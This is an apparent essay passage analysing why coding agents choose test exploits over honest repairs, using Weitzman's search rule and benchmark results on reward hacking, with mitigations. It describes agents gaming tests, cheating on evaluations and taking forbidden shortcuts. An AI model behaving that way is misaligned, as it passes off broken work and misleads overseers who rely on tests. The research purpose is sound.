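In an example from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the resulting order starts with the option that is more expensive, riskier and worse on average. A firm could develop two technologies but would use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second costs 20 and saves 240 with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Without the delays and interest that Weitzman includes, the first has an index of 70 and the second 140, so the firm should start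 with the second. It stops if the second succeeds and can still develop the first if it fails.

When an option either passes with probability p or fails, and c is no greater than p, the left side of the equation is p(1 − σ), so

σ = 1 − c/p

The agent should therefore start with the option that has the highest chance of passing per unit of cost. Weitzman notes that this rule was already well known for finding a lost object and cites, among others, a paper by Joseph Kadane and Herbert Simon.

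With two options, A and B, the rule is easy to check. The agent fails only if both options fail, so it passes equally often in either order. Starting with A costs c<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)c<sub>B</sub> on average, and starting with B costs c<sub>B</sub> + (1 − p<sub>B</sub>)c<sub>A</sub>. Starting with A therefore costs less on average exactly when c<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>A</sub> is smaller than c<sub>B</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>.

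For the booking program, the honest repair has an index of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 and the exploit has an index of 1 − 0.02/0.95 = 0.98, so the agent tries the exploit first. In 1,000 such tasks, 950 exploits pass. In the other 50, the agent attempts an honest repair, and 25 of those pass. So 950 of the 975 accepted repairs, or 97 percent, are exploits.

If the agent tried the honest repair first, it would pass just as often and only 49 percent of the accepted repairs would be exploits, but it would spend an average of 0.21 per task instead of 0.03. An agent that ignored its costs would have no reason to prefer either order, so the preference for trying the exploit first comes entirely from optimizing the whole decision problem, including costs. Armstrong's argument that satisficers will turn into maximizers assumes that easy options come up first. An agent that follows Weitzman's rule meets this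 assumption for options that are both easy and likely to pass.

Weitzman acknowledges that the rule has limits. It assumes that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, but a failed honest repair may show that the fault is difficult, which makes a second honest attempt less attractive and the exploit more attractive. The rule also assumes that the agent tests an option before choosing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) allows the chooser to take an option without inspecting it, as a coding agent does when it submits a repair without running the tests. This can change both the best order and the best stopping rule.

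### Cheaper computing and milder selection

If every cost falls by a factor of 100, the indexes become 0.996 and 0.9998. The exploit still comes first, because dividing both costs by the same number doesn't change which option has the lower ratio of cost to chance of passing. But the agent now gains only 0.0018 per task from getting the order right, instead of 0.18, so a nearly optimal agent might start with either option.

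Raising all the costs makes things worse. If they triple, an honest repair costs 0.6, more than a 50 percent chance of passing is worth, so its index falls below zero and the agent never attempts it. The exploit's index is still 0.94. A general deliberation cost, which would make the clinic's planning agent milder, could therefore also stop it from attempting honest repairs.

Greater skill at honest work may not change the order either. If honest repairs always passed but still cost 0.2, their index would be 0.8, still below the exploit's. If their chance of passing stayed the same, their cost would have to fall about 19-fold, to 0.01, to change the order, assuming the exploit's cost did not change.

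The pass mark puts little pressure on the stated objective. In 20 tasks, the agent tries 20 exploits and about one honest repair, and about 19.5 of these 21 attempts pass. This acceptance rate of 93 percent amounts to 0.1 bits of pressure. Under Taylor's bound, selecting from these attempts can multiply the expected harm by at most 1.08. The bound is not reassuring here, because 20 of the 21 attempts are exploits before any selection.

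Milder selection would not help either. Every repair scores either 0 or 1, so any threshold above 0 accepts the same repairs. An agent that submitted its first attempt without running the tests would exert no selection pressure, but it would still submit an exploit every time.

A defender of the pressure view can object that these attempts are the wrong base distribution, because the agent considered the chance of passing when it decided what to try. This is a good objection. Suppose only one in a thousand repairs that programmers ordinarily write is an exploit. The agent then exerts nearly ten bits of pressure relative to those repairs, almost all of it through the order of its attempts. A satisficer that drew at random from the programmers' repairs would exert one bit, and only about one in 500 of its accepted repairs would be an exploit.

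But an agent that always started with whichever repair took the least work, without considering the tests, would also begin with the exploit. The stated objective would play no part in the order, so exploits would dominate the base distribution itself. The pressure on the stated objective would really be low, but nearly every accepted repair would still be an exploit.

### How often coding agents game their tests

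In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to put the instructions first. An agent that followed the instructions could not pass, so every pass was an exploit. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve faults in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9 percent of the time.

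These rates show how willing an agent is to use an exploit when nothing else will pass, but not whether it would prefer an exploit to an honest answer with a reasonable chance of passing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, all of which the agents could complete honestly. Among 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One task took about eight tool calls to complete honestly, but in one run OpenAI's o3 used a shortcut to reach the answer in two.

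Even the highest of these rates is far below the 97 percent in the worked example. Either the exploits were harder to find than the example assumes, or the models were not simply trading effort against the chance of passing.

An agent can also write a program that passes its tests but is wrong, without trying to cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that checked features one at a time and hidden tests that checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent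 had built features that worked separately but failed in combination.

One of those rare exploits looks more like a case of too much pressure on the visible score. A search for the highest visible score produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search rejected it for a fake that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An agent that stopped at 50 percent of the visible tests might have kept the genuine compiler.

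More recent evidence comes from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. In a June post, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on how it scored the cheating:

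| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The post doesn't give the cheating rate, but it must have been substantial on long tasks, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of them.

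Coding agents do not always game tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a 2026 study of four coding agents, screened 504 steps of work for tampering and found no case in which an agent's code passed while the original tests failed.

### Saving effort or learning to pass

Two explanations fit much of this evidence. Agents may use exploits to save effort, as they would if they followed Weitzman's rule. Or training may have rewarded them for passing tests, so they learned to pass by whatever means worked.

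Thaman provides some evidence for the first. Each task also had a harder version with the same exploits available, where a successful honest run typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second rise is too small to be significant by itself. But the harder versions also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks, which made honest attempts less likely to succeed. The extra effort, the lower chance of passing, or both could therefore explain the higher rates.

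Some models also wrote reasons that resemble Weitzman's rule. One described an exploit as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". This is only weak support, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

Part of the evidence that training affects the use of exploits comes from two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement from rewards, used them in 13.9 percent. Thaman notes that all of the models' training after the shared base differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap.

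Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on mathematics and coding problems, with and without loopholes in the problems or the scoring. The models with loopholes learned to use them. When the researchers cut these models' reasoning short, the models could often already give the answer that earned the reward. Yet the normal length of their reasoning did not distinguish them from the honest models. An agent trying to save effort would presumably have stopped writing, as the smallest model did in one of the coding experiments. For the others, a reward for passing seems to have been enough to teach them to use the loopholes.

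The two explanations can also be true together, because developers sometimes train models to save effort. *FrogNano*, a 2026 paper on a small coding agent, gives a successful run of n tokens a reward of 1 up to an allowance of N tokens, and beyond that

1 − α ln(n/N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.1 and an honest repair uses ten times the allowance. It earns about 0.77, while an exploit that stays within the allowance earns 1 if the tests accept it. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a simple penalty on length encourages answers that are short and wrong, and gives its reward for brevity only to correct answers. This works only if whatever checks the answers can recognize an exploit.

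Neither explanation accounts for the effect of instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests, its exploit rate on one set of short problems fell from 92 percent to 1 percent. The instruction changed neither the tests nor the chance of passing them honestly, so an agent that cared only about passing the tests and saving effort would have had no reason to behave differently.

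An experiment could separate the explanations by varying effort and the chance of passing independently. Suppose an exploit always takes ten tool calls and passes 80 percent of the time, and the agents have learned these figures from practice. An honest answer takes five calls and passes 60 percent of the time in one task, and takes 20 calls and passes 90 percent of the time in another. An agent that weighs effort as in Weitzman's rule would be honest in the five-call task and use the exploit in the 20-call task. An agent that wants the surest pass would do the opposite, and one with a fixed habit of using exploits would use them in both.

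To find out where these tendencies come from, researchers could train four copies of one model, two on tests that accept exploits and two on tests that reject them. They would also penalize one copy in each pair for length. If the penalty barely changed the rate of exploits, pressure to save effort during training would be an unlikely cause.

### What the satisficer's defender can reply

A defender of satisficing can reply that the tests are at fault. Satisficing limits how hard an agent searches for high scores, so nobody should expect it to help when the easiest answer to write is a wrong one that passes. The clinic should make the exploit less likely to pass or harder to try.

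The next table shows what stricter tests would achieve if honest repairs still passed half the time.

| Chance that the exploit passes | Agent tries first | Tasks that end in an exploit | Tasks that end in an honest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Exploit | 95% | 2.5% |
| 50% | Exploit | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | Exploit | 10% | 45% |
| 4% | Honest repair | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | Honest repair | 0% | 50% |

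The order changes when the exploit's chance of passing drops below 5 percent. Below 2 percent, the exploit is no longer worth its cost, so the agent never tries it. Stricter tests help even before the order changes, because they reject more of the exploits the agent tries.

Experiments support this reply. In Thaman's tasks, stricter checks and limits on which files the agents could reach cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and barely changed the agents' success rate. Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated exploits by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Showing agents more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on a compiler task.

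Penalizing exploits also works if the clinic can detect them. The agent would try the honest repair first if the expected penalty for trying an exploit were more than 0.36. It would still try the exploit whenever the honest repair failed, so nearly half of all tasks would end in an exploit. To prevent this, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.93. If the clinic caught only half of the exploits, the penalty for each one caught would have to be nearly 1.9, almost twice the value of a pass.

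A smaller charge is enough if the agent can also get some credit for asking for help. An expected charge of 0.48 lowers the exploit's index to about 0.47, so if asking for help is worth 0.5, the agent will attempt the honest repair and, if it fails, ask for help. Without any charge, asking for help would have to be worth more than 0.98. Real agents may need less encouragement. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's exploit rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

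The harm in these cases also differs from the harm that safety researchers fear from maximizers. Marklund and colleagues study catastrophes that require great competence, and they note that most documented cases of reward hacking have been benign. A lazy repair that leaves a booking program broken is a nuisance, and the clinic can reverse it once somebody notices. But if the same agent maintained software that controlled drug doses, a false pass could do serious harm without any skilful search.

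Good tests take a lot of work to write, and the clinic might ask another agent to write them. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) found that four coding agents each built faithful tests from written specifications for at most 63 percent of 291 tasks. Some of the tests were stricter than the specification, so they rejected correct programs. If stricter tests halved the honest repair's chance of passing, to 25 percent, its index would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The agent would then try the exploit first unless the tests let through fewer than one exploit in 40.
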